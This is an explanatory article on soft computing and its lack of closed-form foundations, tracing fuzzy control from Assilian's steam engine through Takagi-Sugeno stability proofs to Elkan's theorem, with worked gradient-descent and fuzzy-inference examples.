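# Soft computing (neural networks, genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic) and its lack of closed-form foundations

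## What soft computing is and what it means to lack a closed form

Soft computing is a family of computing methods that accept approximate answers to handle problems on which exact methods are slow, resource-intensive or useless. Its best-known members are fuzzy logic, which works with vague categories such as "hot"; neural networks, which are trained by adjusting numerical weights until their outputs match a set of examples; and genetic algorithms, which start with a population of poor solutions and repeatedly select and recombine the better ones to produce good solutions. Lotfi Zadeh, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, coined the term "soft computing" in the early 1990s.

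Engineers were using neural networks, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic before anyone could derive their results from a formula or prove that they would work. Soft computing can therefore be described as lacking closed-form foundations, where a closed form is an expression that one can evaluate directly instead of searching for the answer. The phrase covers several shortcomings, including some that are routine in respectable mathematics and others that strongly affect whether anyone should trust the result.

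### The three methods

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary, so if "hot" starts at 25 degrees, a room at 24.99 is not hot at all. A fuzzy set instead gives each thing a membership degree from 0 to 1, so a room at 26 degrees might be hot to degree 0.6. *Soft computing* (Bonissone, 1997) distinguishes membership, which is how far a given thing satisfies a loosely defined description, from probability, which concerns whether an uncertain outcome will fall inside a well-defined region. The 0.6 reflects the vagueness of "hot", since the room's temperature is known. An engineer writes rules in these vague terms ("if the room is hot, turn up the fan"), and a calculation blends all the rules that partly apply into one output. The engineer can adjust the rules and the curves that turn temperatures into degrees of membership, but in the original form of the method, only experience of what works guides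 those adjustments.

Zadeh took human reasoning, not biology, as his model, and his examples come from everyday speech. In *Some reflections on soft computing, granular computing and their roles*, Zadeh (1998) observes that people describe hair as long, short or "not very long". They reason perfectly well with these labels, although none has a sharp boundary.

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. The weights store what the network has learned. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer for each example. A procedure called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the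 direction that reduces the error. The network resembles a brain only loosely. A unit sums signals from many others, as a nerve cell does, but back-propagation is an application of calculus and was not modelled on biology.

Genetic algorithms borrow more from biology, taking selection, inheritance, mutation and recombination from evolution. The program starts with a population of candidate solutions written as strings; a string of six ones and zeros might say which of six components to put in a circuit. It scores every candidate with a fitness function, keeps the better ones, and produces new candidates by random changes (mutation) and by splicing two parents together (crossover), so that the front of 110010 and the back of 001111 give 110111. A programmer writes the fitness function in advance, which makes the process closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. The score is also a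 much poorer signal than the one that trains a neural network, because it ranks the candidates but doesn't show how to improve them. Bonissone accordingly describes network training as a fine-grained local search and the genetic algorithm as a coarse global one.

Zadeh thought the methods belonged together because of these differences, and he called them complementary rather than competitive. By the late 1990s engineers were combining them. Bonissone's survey includes genetic algorithms that choose a neural network's layout, fuzzy rules that control how fast a network trains, and fuzzy controllers tuned by back-propagation.

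### Zadeh's programme

Zadeh dated the idea of soft computing, which was meant as a toolbox of methods, to the last months of 1990. *What is Soft Computing?* (Magdalena, 2010) quotes a recollection in which he complained that scientists tend to be nationalistic about their methods, with each camp claiming that its own are superior to all others. He cited the proverb that to a man with a hammer, everything looks like a nail.

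The tools shared the principle that a method should be only as precise as its task requires. Zadeh (1994), in *Fuzzy logic, neural networks, and soft computing*, defined the field by its aims of "tractability, robustness, low cost, and high MIQ (machine intelligence quotient)", which it pursues by exploiting a tolerance for imprecision and uncertainty. Zadeh's example of this principle was parking a car. People park easily because nobody specifies the final position exactly. If the driver had to stop within a few millimetres and a fraction of a degree of a given position, parking would take hours or days of manoeuvring and measurement. He concluded that high precision takes a lot of time and resources.

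The parking example shows that a looser specification makes a task easier, but it gives no reason to think that a particular method will do the easier task dependably. The driver can also tolerate imprecision only in where the car ends up, not in whether it hits the car behind. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Zadeh claimed that only fuzzy logic could solve the parking problem. He said control theory would fail because it ignored the tolerance for imprecision, and neural networks would fail because a strategy is much harder to learn than a sequence of moves. He had no calculation to support this judgement about difficulty.

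Zadeh (1994), in *The role of fuzzy logic in modeling, identification and control*, suggested that control theory might need a profound shift from hard computing to soft. In the paper with the parking example, he wrote that one could argue that soft computing, rather than traditional hard computing, should be the foundation of artificial intelligence, and that this "may well become a widely held position". Something like this did happen, but through neural networks rather than the fuzzy logic he had invented. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, treats deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as the most influential part of AI research, and describes a field that has advanced mainly by experiment, with limited understanding of how or why its systems work.

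Zadeh's own list of soft computing methods also included probabilistic reasoning, under which he at first filed genetic algorithms. Because the list kept changing, other writers looked for a definition that did not depend on it. Magdalena reports one by Kercel that comes close to the subject of closed forms. In this definition, hard computing uses an explicit model of the process in question, while soft computing infers an implicit model from the problem and the data. On all of these accounts, the imprecision lies in the problem or the answer, not in the mathematics. A membership degree of 0.6 is an exact number, and Zadeh insisted that even his theory of "computing with words" was well defined and had a mathematical foundation.

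### Four things that can be missing

Mathematicians have no settled definition of a closed form. Borwein and Crandall (2010) discuss seven approaches in *Closed Forms*. The common core is an expression built from finitely many standard operations, such as addition, roots, logarithms and sines, but it is hard to agree on which operations to allow. The schoolbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), holds only for small swings. For wide swings, the exact answer contains an elliptic integral, a function that can't be built from the usual calculator operations. An encyclopaedia entry that Borwein and Crandall quote called that form insoluble. They object that a computer can calculate it to ten digits in three short steps. On their view, the elliptic integral should count as a closed form, and whether a problem has one depends partly on which functions people have found useful enough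 to name.

For a method like a neural network, the question is broader, and the complaint that it lacks foundations can mean any of four things.

In the narrowest sense, a closed form is a solution formula that takes a problem and returns the best weights, rules or design in a single evaluation, as the quadratic formula returns the roots of a quadratic equation. Soft computing methods normally have no such formula and find answers by search, repeated correction or an engineer's tuning.

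A prediction is a calculation of how well the method or the finished system will perform, made without running it. An engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear before anyone cuts the steel. Nguyen writes that deep learning researchers more often start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there, so their successes come from experiments and seldom confirm a forecast.

A guarantee is a proved statement about behaviour, such as that a search will converge, that a controller will keep its machine stable, or that an error will stay below some bound. A guarantee can exist even when there is no formula.

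Finally, an explanation is an account, which a person can check, of why a particular system gives the outputs it gives. A system can be reliable without one. Nguyen compares this to medicine, where treatments can be dependable even though doctors only partly understand how they work.

### A line, a curve and a network

Three small problems show how these differ. The first is to find the straight line that best fits the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), meaning the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between it and the points. This is a least-squares problem, and a formula gives its solution. The x values average 2 and the y values average 5/3. Each point's difference from the x average, multiplied by its difference from the y average, gives 2/3, 0 and 1/3, which add up to 1. The squared differences from the x average add up to 2. The best line has a slope equal to the first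 total divided by the second, or 0.5, and an intercept of 5/3 − 0.5 × 2, or 2/3.

With least squares, we can also calculate how much the slope will vary before taking any measurements. If the errors in the y values are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the slope will have a standard deviation of σ/√2. The result is also easy to interpret, because each additional unit of x adds half a unit to the estimate.

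One could also reach the same line without the formula, by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Start with any parameters, find the direction in which the error falls most steeply, take a small step that way, and repeat. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its slope in each direction and η for the step size. Begin with slope 0 and intercept 0, which gives a total squared error of 9. The gradient there is −22 for the slope and −10 for the intercept. A step size of 0.01 moves the line to slope 0.22 and intercept 0.10, and the error drops to 4.13. A step size of 0.1 moves it to slope 2.2 and intercept 1.0, far past the target, and the error jumps to 47.76. A standard result says which steps are safe: the error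 falls every time if η is below 2/L, where L now stands for the greatest curvature of the error surface. Here that limit is about 0.06.

The second problem is to estimate a probability. Suppose that four students revise for 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and that the second and fourth pass an exam while the others fail. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(wx+b)), for the chance of passing after x hours. The best w and b are those that make the observed results most probable. The equations for them contain exponentials within fractions, summed over all the students, and in general cannot be rearranged to give a formula for w and b. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) gives this as the usual reason for turning to gradient descent. The even spacing of these four students reduces their case to a cubic equation, which does have a formula, but real data rarely simplify this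 way. Gradient descent gives a w of about 0.91 and a b of about −2.27, which puts the chance of passing at one half after two and a half hours.

Lacking a formula makes no practical difference here, because the problem is convex. A straight line between any two points on a convex error surface never dips below the surface, so every local minimum is global, and a search cannot get stuck in a worse one. When no threshold separates the passes from the failures, as with these students, the best curve is also unique if the inputs are not redundant; *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) states the conditions. Gradient descent with a small enough step will therefore approach that curve from any starting point.

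The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. If the two students who revised longest had been the two who passed, a steeper curve would always fit better, so there would be no best w, though the error would still fall towards zero. For separable data like this, scaled to a bounded size, *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) gives 8 as the step size below which theory guarantees that the error decreases at every step. Larger steps can also work, and can even be faster, but the error may rise and fall for a while before it declines steadily.

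The third problem, training a network with more than one layer, loses convexity as well. The smallest example multiplies the input by a weight w and the result by a second weight v, leaving out the nonlinear function between the layers to keep the arithmetic simple. If the network is meant to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, the squared error is (vw − 1)². This error is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is 1 at the halfway point, where both weights are 0. A convex surface cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so this surface is not convex. It is also level at the halfway point, so a search that follows the slope would never move from there, even though the point is not a minimum.

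In this toy case both valleys are equally deep. For a network with millions of weights, the general theory doesn't rule out valleys that end well above the lowest point, and Nguyen notes that simple nonconvex problems had led people to expect gradient descent to get trapped in them. Simon and colleagues write that the classical results gave complete guarantees for simple, convex models, while large networks train and perform better than those results can guarantee or explain. Proofs that gradient descent converges in easy settings are a good reason to try it in hard ones, but they don't cover the hard ones.

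### When a missing formula does no harm

Most of applied mathematics works without closed forms. Fifth-degree equations have no general solution in terms of arithmetic and roots, yet nobody considers their solutions mysterious. For example, 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 is 5 when x is 0 and −3 when x is 1, so the equation 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the left side is slightly positive, so there is a solution in the upper half of that range. Each further halving doubles the precision, and after twenty of them the solution is known to within a millionth. Borwein and Crandall think it "increasingly perverse" to treat the root of this equation differently from that of the corresponding fourth-degree equation, for which a formula exists.

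Most differential equations, the usual language of physics, also lack closed-form solutions. The Lane–Emden equation, which describes the pressure inside an idealised star, has known exact solutions when its constant n equals 0, 1 or 5. In the first two cases the star's radius is √6 and π. For n = 2, Borwein and Crandall know of no convenient formula, but they have calculated the radius to dozens of digits, beginning 4.352874595946. A formula would be useful mainly for the insight it might give into the rest of the solution, since an astronomer who wants the radius can use the calculated value.

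These answers are trustworthy because their error is bounded. In the quintic, the true solution always lies inside the shrinking interval. Interval arithmetic applies the same idea to whole calculations by replacing every number with an upper and a lower limit. This can take a lot of computation. Borwein and Crandall describe a photon bouncing between circular mirrors, where tiny errors grow at each bounce, so following it to time 2000 requires starting with intervals smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. But the final interval is certain to contain the true answer, and more computation narrows it.

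Logistic regression belongs in this group as far as its training goes, but a large neural network mostly does not. Tolerance for imprecision, in Zadeh's sense, is harmless when someone knows how large the imprecision can get. More computing time will usually lower a large network's error on the training examples, but it does not give an error interval for the network's answer to a new question. Nguyen points out that there is also no robust general way to tell when a new input is too unlike the training data.

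### A formula too long to read

In one respect the complaint about closed forms is simply wrong about neural networks. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a closed form. With one input and two units in the middle layer it might read

y = v₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂) + c,

which is seven numbers and a standard function that any scientific calculator has. Larger networks have formulas of the same kind with millions of numbers in them, or trillions. Anyone who holds the weights can evaluate the expression directly. What has no formula is the way from the data to the weights.

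A person can have an expression and still not understand it, and mathematicians face this problem too. Borwein and Crandall print an integral from physics whose explicit form fills most of a page, to show the difference between an answer a person can grasp and one that is useful to a computer. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding deep learning to its complexity. They say nothing about the process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and every step of training, and they are confident that simple regularities underlie it. Nguyen is less sure and allows that some networks may have no short description that a person could follow.

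A fuzzy controller is at the other end of the scale. It is also an explicit formula, but its builder wrote it as a short list of rules in ordinary words, so anyone can look up which rules produced a given output. Its early users could explain its outputs from the start but had no guarantee that it would work.

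## The steam engine controller: fuzzy rules that worked before they were analysed

Ebrahim Mamdani, an engineer at Queen Mary College in London, and his doctoral student Sedrak Assilian were the first to run a real machine, a model steam engine, with fuzzy rules. Assilian explains in his 1974 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, that the aim was to find out whether learning controllers, which had done well in simulations, would also work on real equipment. They mostly didn't, so Mamdani and Assilian turned to fuzzy logic to get round the problem.

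The engine had two inputs, the heat under its boiler and the opening of its throttle, and two outputs, steam pressure and running speed. Every ten seconds a small computer read the pressure and speed. It could then change the heat by up to seven steps on a scale of 32 and the throttle by up to two on a scale of ten. Assilian treated the task as two control loops, one adjusting the heat to hold the pressure at a target and the other adjusting the throttle to do the same for speed. The loops interfered with each other because a faster engine uses more steam, which lowers the pressure.

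He first tested the engine and fitted a simple linear model to it, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. The real engine was nonlinear. Its response depended on the size and direction of the change and on the engine's state at the time, so the numbers in the model were averages.

### The conventional controller

The standard industrial controller is the PID, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the current error, meaning the gap between the target and the reading, a PID controller's output is

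K(e + (1/T₁)∫e dt + T₂ de/dt).

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing K, T₁ and T₂.

Assilian calculated these constants from his model. Both the full PID and a version without the derivative term overshot the target by a lot at first, though he had asked for a large change. The derivative term made very little difference, which he could explain from earlier work on control. That work had shown that a plant (the system being controlled) that responds like his model, with no delay, does best with only the proportional and integral terms.

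He got better results from a third design, related to the PID, with a single adjustable number that sets how quickly the engine should approach its target. He raised this number by trial on the running engine until he judged the pressure control very good. This controller became the benchmark for everything that followed, so even the conventional side of the comparison depended partly on trial and error.

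### An inconsistent teacher

Assilian trained two kinds of learning controller by running the engine himself while the program recorded what he did. One kind used simple artificial neurons, and the other estimated from past examples how probable each action was in a given state. After many days of training, the results were still very poor.

The program had trouble learning from Assilian because he controlled the engine inconsistently. Starting from the same state on three different days, he steered it along three quite different paths. According to his spoken notes from one run, he lowered the heat four steps because the pressure was too high, raised it three steps 20 seconds later because the pressure was falling too fast, and then lowered it one step because three seemed too many. When he used the conventional controller as the teacher instead, the program learned something, but a mismatch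 remained because the controller acted on exact readings while the program received rounded ones. The same input therefore sometimes came with different actions.

Assilian concluded that an operator knows what to do but has great difficulty putting it into numbers, and so needed a way to give instructions in words. Gaines and Shaw (1985) give a slightly different account in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*. They write that a controller starting from nothing failed to learn before the engine ran out of water, so Mamdani and Assilian used verbal rules to give it a reasonable starting point, and that further learning only made the controller worse. In both accounts, the rules were more useful than the learning.

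### From words to a heater setting

Assilian wrote down what he would do in each region of the engine's behaviour, which gave him eleven rules for the heater and eleven for the throttle. One rule, paraphrased, was to increase the heat a lot if the pressure was far below the target and wasn't already approaching it quickly. For each vague term he made a table of membership degrees. On a scale where the pressure error ran from −6 to +6, "positive big" was true to degree 1 at +6, 0.8 at +5, 0.4 at +4 and 0.1 at +3.

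A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the pressure is 3 units below its target and has risen by 0.8 units since the last reading. The controller has three rules:

1. If the pressure is low and steady, make a large increase in heat.
2. If the pressure is low and rising, make a small increase.
3. If the pressure is about right and rising, make a small decrease.

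Each term's membership function is a triangle. "Low" peaks at 4 units below the target and falls to zero at 8 units below and at the target itself, so the present pressure, 3 units below the target, is low to degree 0.75. "About right" peaks at the target and falls to zero 4 units either side, so the same pressure is about right to degree 0.25. For the change in pressure, "steady" peaks at 0 and falls to zero at −2 and 2, while "rising" peaks at 2 and falls to zero at 0 and 4. A rise of 0.8 is therefore steady to degree 0.6 and rising to degree 0.4.

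A rule whose conditions are joined by "and" applies only to the degree that its least satisfied condition holds. Rule 1 applies to degree 0.6, the smaller of 0.75 and 0.6. Rule 2 applies to degree 0.4 and rule 3 to degree 0.25.

The conclusions are triangles too. "Large increase" peaks at 4 heater steps, "small increase" at 2 and "small decrease" at −2, and each falls to zero two steps either side of its peak. The program cuts off each triangle at the height to which its rule applies, and then takes the maximum wherever the triangles overlap:

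| Change in heater steps | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The heater needs a single number, usually the centre of gravity of the combined shape. Khalid and Omatu's *Fuzzy Logic Control* gives the formula, which multiplies each step by its degree, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the degrees. That gives 6.1/3.15, or about 1.94, so the heat goes up by two steps.

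Assilian instead chose the action with the highest degree, which in this example would raise the heat by four steps rather than two. He considered the choice of method a matter for the designer, and noted a weakness in his own, since the controller will carry out the top-ranked action even if its degree is only 0.1. More than fifteen years later, Lee (1990) reported in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* that there was still no systematic procedure for designing a fuzzy controller.

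### Two attempts and a tie

In the first trial the pressure climbed well towards its target but then wandered around it. A monitoring program had recorded which rules contributed to each action, and Assilian used this record to find a sensible-sounding rule that left the heat unchanged whenever the pressure was near its target and barely moving. Under that rule, nothing would stop the pressure from dropping further if it was slightly low and slowly falling. He narrowed the rule, strengthened two others, added four new ones, and deleted two throttle rules that had trapped the speed just short of its target. The second version, with 24 rules, worked well.

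Assilian plotted the best pressure curves from the fuzzy and conventional controllers on the same graph and found it difficult to choose between them. The same was true of speed. Gaines and Shaw describe the conventional controller as a PID controller tuned for optimum performance, but the conventional curve in the thesis belongs to the single-number design, and Assilian never tuned his PID on the running engine. His experiment therefore supports only the modest claim that two dozen rules in ordinary words could match a good simple controller on one small engine.

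Assilian also tried an interactive version with thirteen new throttle rules, which held back the throttle until the boiler had built up some pressure, as the driver of a real steam train might. He expected the pressure to rise faster, but it didn't, because the heater was already at full power and the engine used little steam at low speeds. Later the pressure sagged, because the new rules opened the throttle without adding heat to make up for the extra steam. He could explain both results afterwards from his records, but he had no calculation that would have predicted them.

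An industrial test soon followed at a British Steel sinter plant, which baked fine iron ore into lumps. It is reported in the workshop proceedings edited by Mamdani and Gaines (1976), *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*. Air has to pass through the ore mixture, and the mixture's permeability depends on how much water the plant adds. Two of the company's engineers, G. A. Carter and M. J. Hague, replaced the plant's proportional-integral controller with a fuzzy one. The fuzzy controller reduced the standard deviation of the permeability by 40% compared with manual control. The existing controller achieved a 33% reduction in a similar trial, and usually achieved between 20% and 40%.

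Later, the fuzzy controller reduced variation in permeability by only 23% compared with manual control. Halving the scale of its actions increased the reduction to 38%, while doubling the scale made the permeability slightly more variable than under manual control. These results were similar to the conventional controller's, and they show how much the fuzzy controller's performance depended on a setting that the engineers found by trial and error.

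### Kalman's objection and the missing model

Many control theorists disliked this. Gaines and Shaw quote Rudolf Kalman's comment on one of Zadeh's papers. Kalman, who had invented a widely used method of estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, wrote that Zadeh's proposals could be "severely, ferociously, even brutally criticized from a technical point of view", and suggested that the permissive political climate in the United States had encouraged Zadeh's enthusiasm.

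Besides the insult, fuzzy control faced a real technical complaint. Control theorists had spent decades learning to prove that a controller would bring a machine back to its target instead of letting it oscillate or run away. The fuzzy engineers had no such proof for their controllers. At the workshop in January 1976, P. H. Hammond of the Warren Spring Laboratory raised this concern and another about the trial and error that went into the designs.

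Mamdani replied that a stability proof applies only to a mathematical model of the plant, which is not always exact, so the proof can never justify full confidence in the plant itself. He also argued that rules based on common sense could not produce a runaway, and that tuning would cure any oscillation. This second argument was too optimistic, because Carter and Hague had pushed their fuzzy controller to instability in a simulation and it ran away, though more gradually than the conventional controller.

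Mamdani's point about models is stronger, and Gaines and Shaw develop it. They argue that linear theory succeeded largely because engineers designed their machines to be linear, and that optimal control, the most admired theory of the time, required more precise models than anyone could obtain in practice. Some plants had no adequate model at all, but people could still run them. Gaines and Shaw reproduce part of a manual for lime kiln operators, which includes the instruction to reduce the kiln's speed and fuel when the burning zone is drastically cold. A fuzzy controller could use instructions like these almost unchanged.

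This reply is convincing for a lime kiln but less so for the steam engine, where Assilian had a rough model, derived a controller from it, and got equally good results after a little tuning. The reply also shows only that a proof is no better than its model. A proof about an imperfect model can still be useful, because engineers can allow for the model's errors if they have some idea how large they are.

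### A guarantee from a common P

The guarantee came by way of a different kind of fuzzy rule, which Takagi and Sugeno proposed in 1985. The conclusion of each rule is an equation instead of a phrase like "small increase". If x is a list of numbers describing the plant's state, measured from the target so that zero means on target, a typical rule is: if the speed is low, the next state is A₁x. Another matrix, A₂, might apply when the speed is high. Each matrix is a local linear model, and in between the fuzzy model blends them:

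x(t+1) = h₁A₁x(t) + h₂A₂x(t) + … + hᵣAᵣx(t).

The weights h depend on the current state through the membership functions. They are never negative and always add up to 1. Although each piece is linear, the combined model can be nonlinear, like the real plant. *Stability of Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* calls the stability theorem for such models an important breakthrough in the field.

The theorem is due to Tanaka and Sugeno (1992), in *Stability analysis and design of fuzzy control systems*. It applies to the plant and its controller taken together. The system is stable, meaning that it returns to its target from any starting state, if there is one positive definite matrix P for which

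AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P is negative definite for every local model Aᵢ.

The proof uses the function V(x) = xᵀPx. Because P is positive definite, V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so it measures how far the system is from the target. Under the condition, each local model, acting alone, lowers V from any state. V is shaped like a bowl, so its value at a weighted average of several points cannot exceed the weighted average of its values at those points. The blended model's next state is a weighted average of A₁x, A₂x and so on, all of which have a lower V than x. V therefore falls at every step, whatever the weights, and the state shrinks to zero. Mathematicians call such a V a Lyapunov function.

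It might seem enough to check that each local model is stable separately. Tanaka and Sugeno gave an example to show that it isn't:

A₁ = [[1, −0.5], [1, 0]] and A₂ = [[−1, −0.5], [1, 0]].

Each matrix is stable on its own, since four steps with either A₁ or A₂ multiply any state by −1/4. But alternating them can make the state grow without limit. Starting from (1, −1), A₁ gives (1.5, 1), and A₂ then gives (−2, 1.5). The next two pairs of steps lead to (3.75, −2.75) and (−7, 5.125). The growth per pair settles at a factor of about 1.87, the magnitude of the larger eigenvalue of A₂A₁. A common P would make V fall at every step, which is impossible if the state grows without limit, so no common P exists.

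The system can also switch between the models without outside intervention. Suppose that A₁ applies when the two numbers in the state have opposite signs and A₂ applies when they have the same sign. Starting from (1, −1), the system then alternates between the models for ever and the state grows without bound, although both rules look sensible, each is stable in its own region, and neither would cause this growth alone.

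There is usually no formula for P, but a computer can search for it, and the search is a convex problem, like fitting the logistic curve. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system may be stable even if no common P exists. A single P also becomes harder to find as the number of rules grows.

The theorem also needs the local models. Fuzzy control had attracted engineers because it let them do without a model of the plant, but they needed one to get the guarantee. Assilian's rules have verbal conclusions, so they don't supply the matrices that the theorem requires. *Systematic design and stability analysis of a fuzzy logic controller* offers another way to get a guarantee, by relating the accuracy of control to the shapes of the membership functions. It also suggests that engineers may have hesitated to use fuzzy controllers in critical applications mainly because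 there was no definite stability analysis.

### The Sendai trains

Fuzzy controllers have driven trains in the Japanese city of Sendai since 1987, five years before Tanaka and Sugeno's theorem. According to Khalid and Omatu, the system takes safety, passenger comfort, stopping accuracy, running time and energy use into account when controlling a train's speed. They write that it drives as skilfully as a human expert and better than a PID controller, but give no figures for the comparison.

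The train controllers worked differently from the steam engine's. Lee's history of the field lists their method as predictive fuzzy control, which Yasunobu, Miyamoto and colleagues introduced in 1983. Such a controller calculates where each available command would take the train and uses fuzzy rules to judge the outcomes. This requires a model of the train, and a train is much easier to model than a lime kiln. The fuzzy rules handle questions such as how much discomfort to accept for a more accurate stop, where tolerating imprecision makes obvious sense. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, later attributed the success of fuzzy controllers in general to small rule sets and careful tuning rather than to the logic itself.

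### Checking every rule

Years of good service are evidence of reliability, but they cover only the situations that have come up. Formal verification aims to cover every possible situation, which is easy for a controller as small as Assilian's, and he did something close to it. His tuned heater rules depended on 14 levels of pressure error and 13 levels of its change, or 182 combinations. He ran the rules for every combination and tabulated which rule determined the output and to what degree.

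The heater table has no rule for when the pressure is far from its target and approaching it at the fastest recorded rate, so the heat stays as it is. That is probably right, since the pressure is already moving towards its target. In the throttle table, some ordinary states have no rule that applies to a degree above 0.1. A rule set that used all four inputs at this resolution would have 33,124 combinations, which a modern computer could check in moments. But such a check covers only the controller's commands, and predicting whether the engine then behaves well takes a model of the engine.

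Larger controllers soon become impossible to check exhaustively. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA, a fuzzy system that flies simulated combat aircraft and takes in more than 150 inputs. With only three labels per input, a complete rule set for 150 inputs would contain 3¹⁵⁰ rules, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. ALPHA's designers avoided this by arranging many small fuzzy systems in a tree and training them all together with a genetic algorithm.

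One branch estimates how defensive an aircraft should be. A first fuzzy system combines the distance to an enemy with the altitudes of both aircraft to give an effective range. A second combines that range with the enemy's direction and rate of turn. With three labels per input, the two systems need 27 rules each, or 54 in total, while a single system with all five inputs would need 243. The paper acknowledges that splitting up the problem can leave out interactions between the parts. The steam engine is a small example of how interactions can make a reasonable set of rules work badly.

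According to the paper, one strength of this kind of control is that engineers can use formal methods to verify that it follows safety specifications and operating doctrine. This is plausible in principle because a fuzzy system is an explicit formula, so a solver can search for an input that breaks a written rule or prove that there is none. Engineers have done this for neural networks that give pilots collision warnings. But the claim comes from ALPHA's developers, as does much of the evidence of ALPHA's quality. The retired Air Force colonel whose praise appears in the abstract is one of the paper's authors, and formal trials against human pilots were still to come.

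### Whether the rules stay readable

Assilian's rules were readable enough that he could find the one causing trouble, see what was wrong with it and rewrite it. His habit of choosing the highest peak made this easier. In the worked example, that method gives a jump of four steps, which comes from rule 1 alone, while the centre of gravity gives two steps, a compromise among all three rules that can't be traced to any one of them.

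When tuning the controller, he changed the rules and left the membership functions alone, because the definition of "positive big" affects every rule that contains it, and altering it to repair one rule may damage another. He considered letting a program learn the membership degrees but advised against it because this would defeat the linguistic purpose of the method. He thought learning should take place at the level of the rules. Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini later built a controller for the steam engine along these lines, in which a second set of verbal rules revised the first in response to performance. Gaines and Shaw report that it arrived at a strategy similar to the one a human expert had supplied.

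In genetic fuzzy systems, by contrast, Ernest and Cohen describe a genetic algorithm that creates all the components of the controller, with a fitness function that rewards performance. Unless the designer adds some restriction, "far away" can drift from what a pilot would mean by it. Each rule may still be a short English sentence, but there are many rules, and some use quantities produced by other rules. A pilot who wants to know why ALPHA turned away from a fight may learn that its defensiveness was high, but would then have to trace that number back through an effective range and several tuned curves to find out what "high" meant.

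## Elkan's theorem: the dispute over whether fuzzy logic is a sound logic

A stability proof covers a machine and its controller, but fuzzy logic was also meant to be a logic, a set of rules for reasoning from some statements to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2002) describes how, if the members of a fuzzy set are propositions, their degrees of membership can be degrees of truth. One statement can then be truer than another, and "the room is hot" might be true to degree 0.6.

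Charles Elkan, of the University of California, San Diego, thought fuzzy logic was defective. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1993) claimed that an apparently reasonable version of it reduces to ordinary two-valued logic. In August 1994 the magazine IEEE Expert published Elkan's expanded version under the same title, with fifteen replies, several of them angry.

### Four postulates

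Elkan wrote t(A) for the degree of truth of a statement A, and assumed that:

1. t(A and B) is the smaller of t(A) and t(B).
2. t(A or B) is the larger of t(A) and t(B).
3. t(not-A) is 1 − t(A).
4. t(A) = t(B) if A and B are logically equivalent.

The first three are Zadeh's rules, and the steam engine controller used the first one for "and". Elkan then wrote "if A then B" in two ways, as not-(A and not-B) and as B or (not-A and not-B). These are equivalent in ordinary logic, since each is false only when A is true and B is false.

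Suppose A is true to degree 0.3 and B to degree 0.4. Then not-B has degree 0.6, "A and not-B" has 0.3, and "not-(A and not-B)" has 0.7. For the other expression, "B or (not-A and not-B)", not-A has degree 0.7, so "not-A and not-B" has 0.6. The whole expression has the larger of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.6. If the two expressions count as equivalent, postulate 4 requires them to have the same degree. Since 0.7 and 0.6 differ, A and B cannot have the degrees we supposed.

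Elkan's theorem generalises this. If the two expressions are equivalent for all statements A and B, then t(B) always equals either t(A) or 1 − t(A).

The proof starts by comparing the two expressions, whose degrees of truth differ exactly when t(A) is below both t(B) and 1 − t(B). Equivalent expressions must have the same degree, so t(A) must be at least as large as the smaller of t(B) and 1 − t(B). Replacing A with not-A shows that the same is true of 1 − t(A). The smaller of t(A) and 1 − t(A) is therefore no less than the smaller of t(B) and 1 − t(B). Swapping A and B gives the reverse, so the two minimums are equal, and t(B) must be t(A) or 1 − t(A). The system can therefore have at most two degrees, such as 0.3 and 0.7. If even one statement is completely true, the only degrees are 0 and 1.

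Elkan's own proof goes through eight versions of the implication. The systems scientists George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that he had assumed only one equivalence, and that for a single pair of statements it shows only that t(A) + t(B) is at least 1 or t(B) is at most t(A). Elkan answered that he had meant a schema, in which A and B stand for any statements. The theorem is correct on that reading.

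### The weight on the fourth postulate

Postulates 1 to 3 allow any degrees of truth. The collapse to two truth values comes from postulate 4, and only if "logically equivalent" is defined as in another logic.

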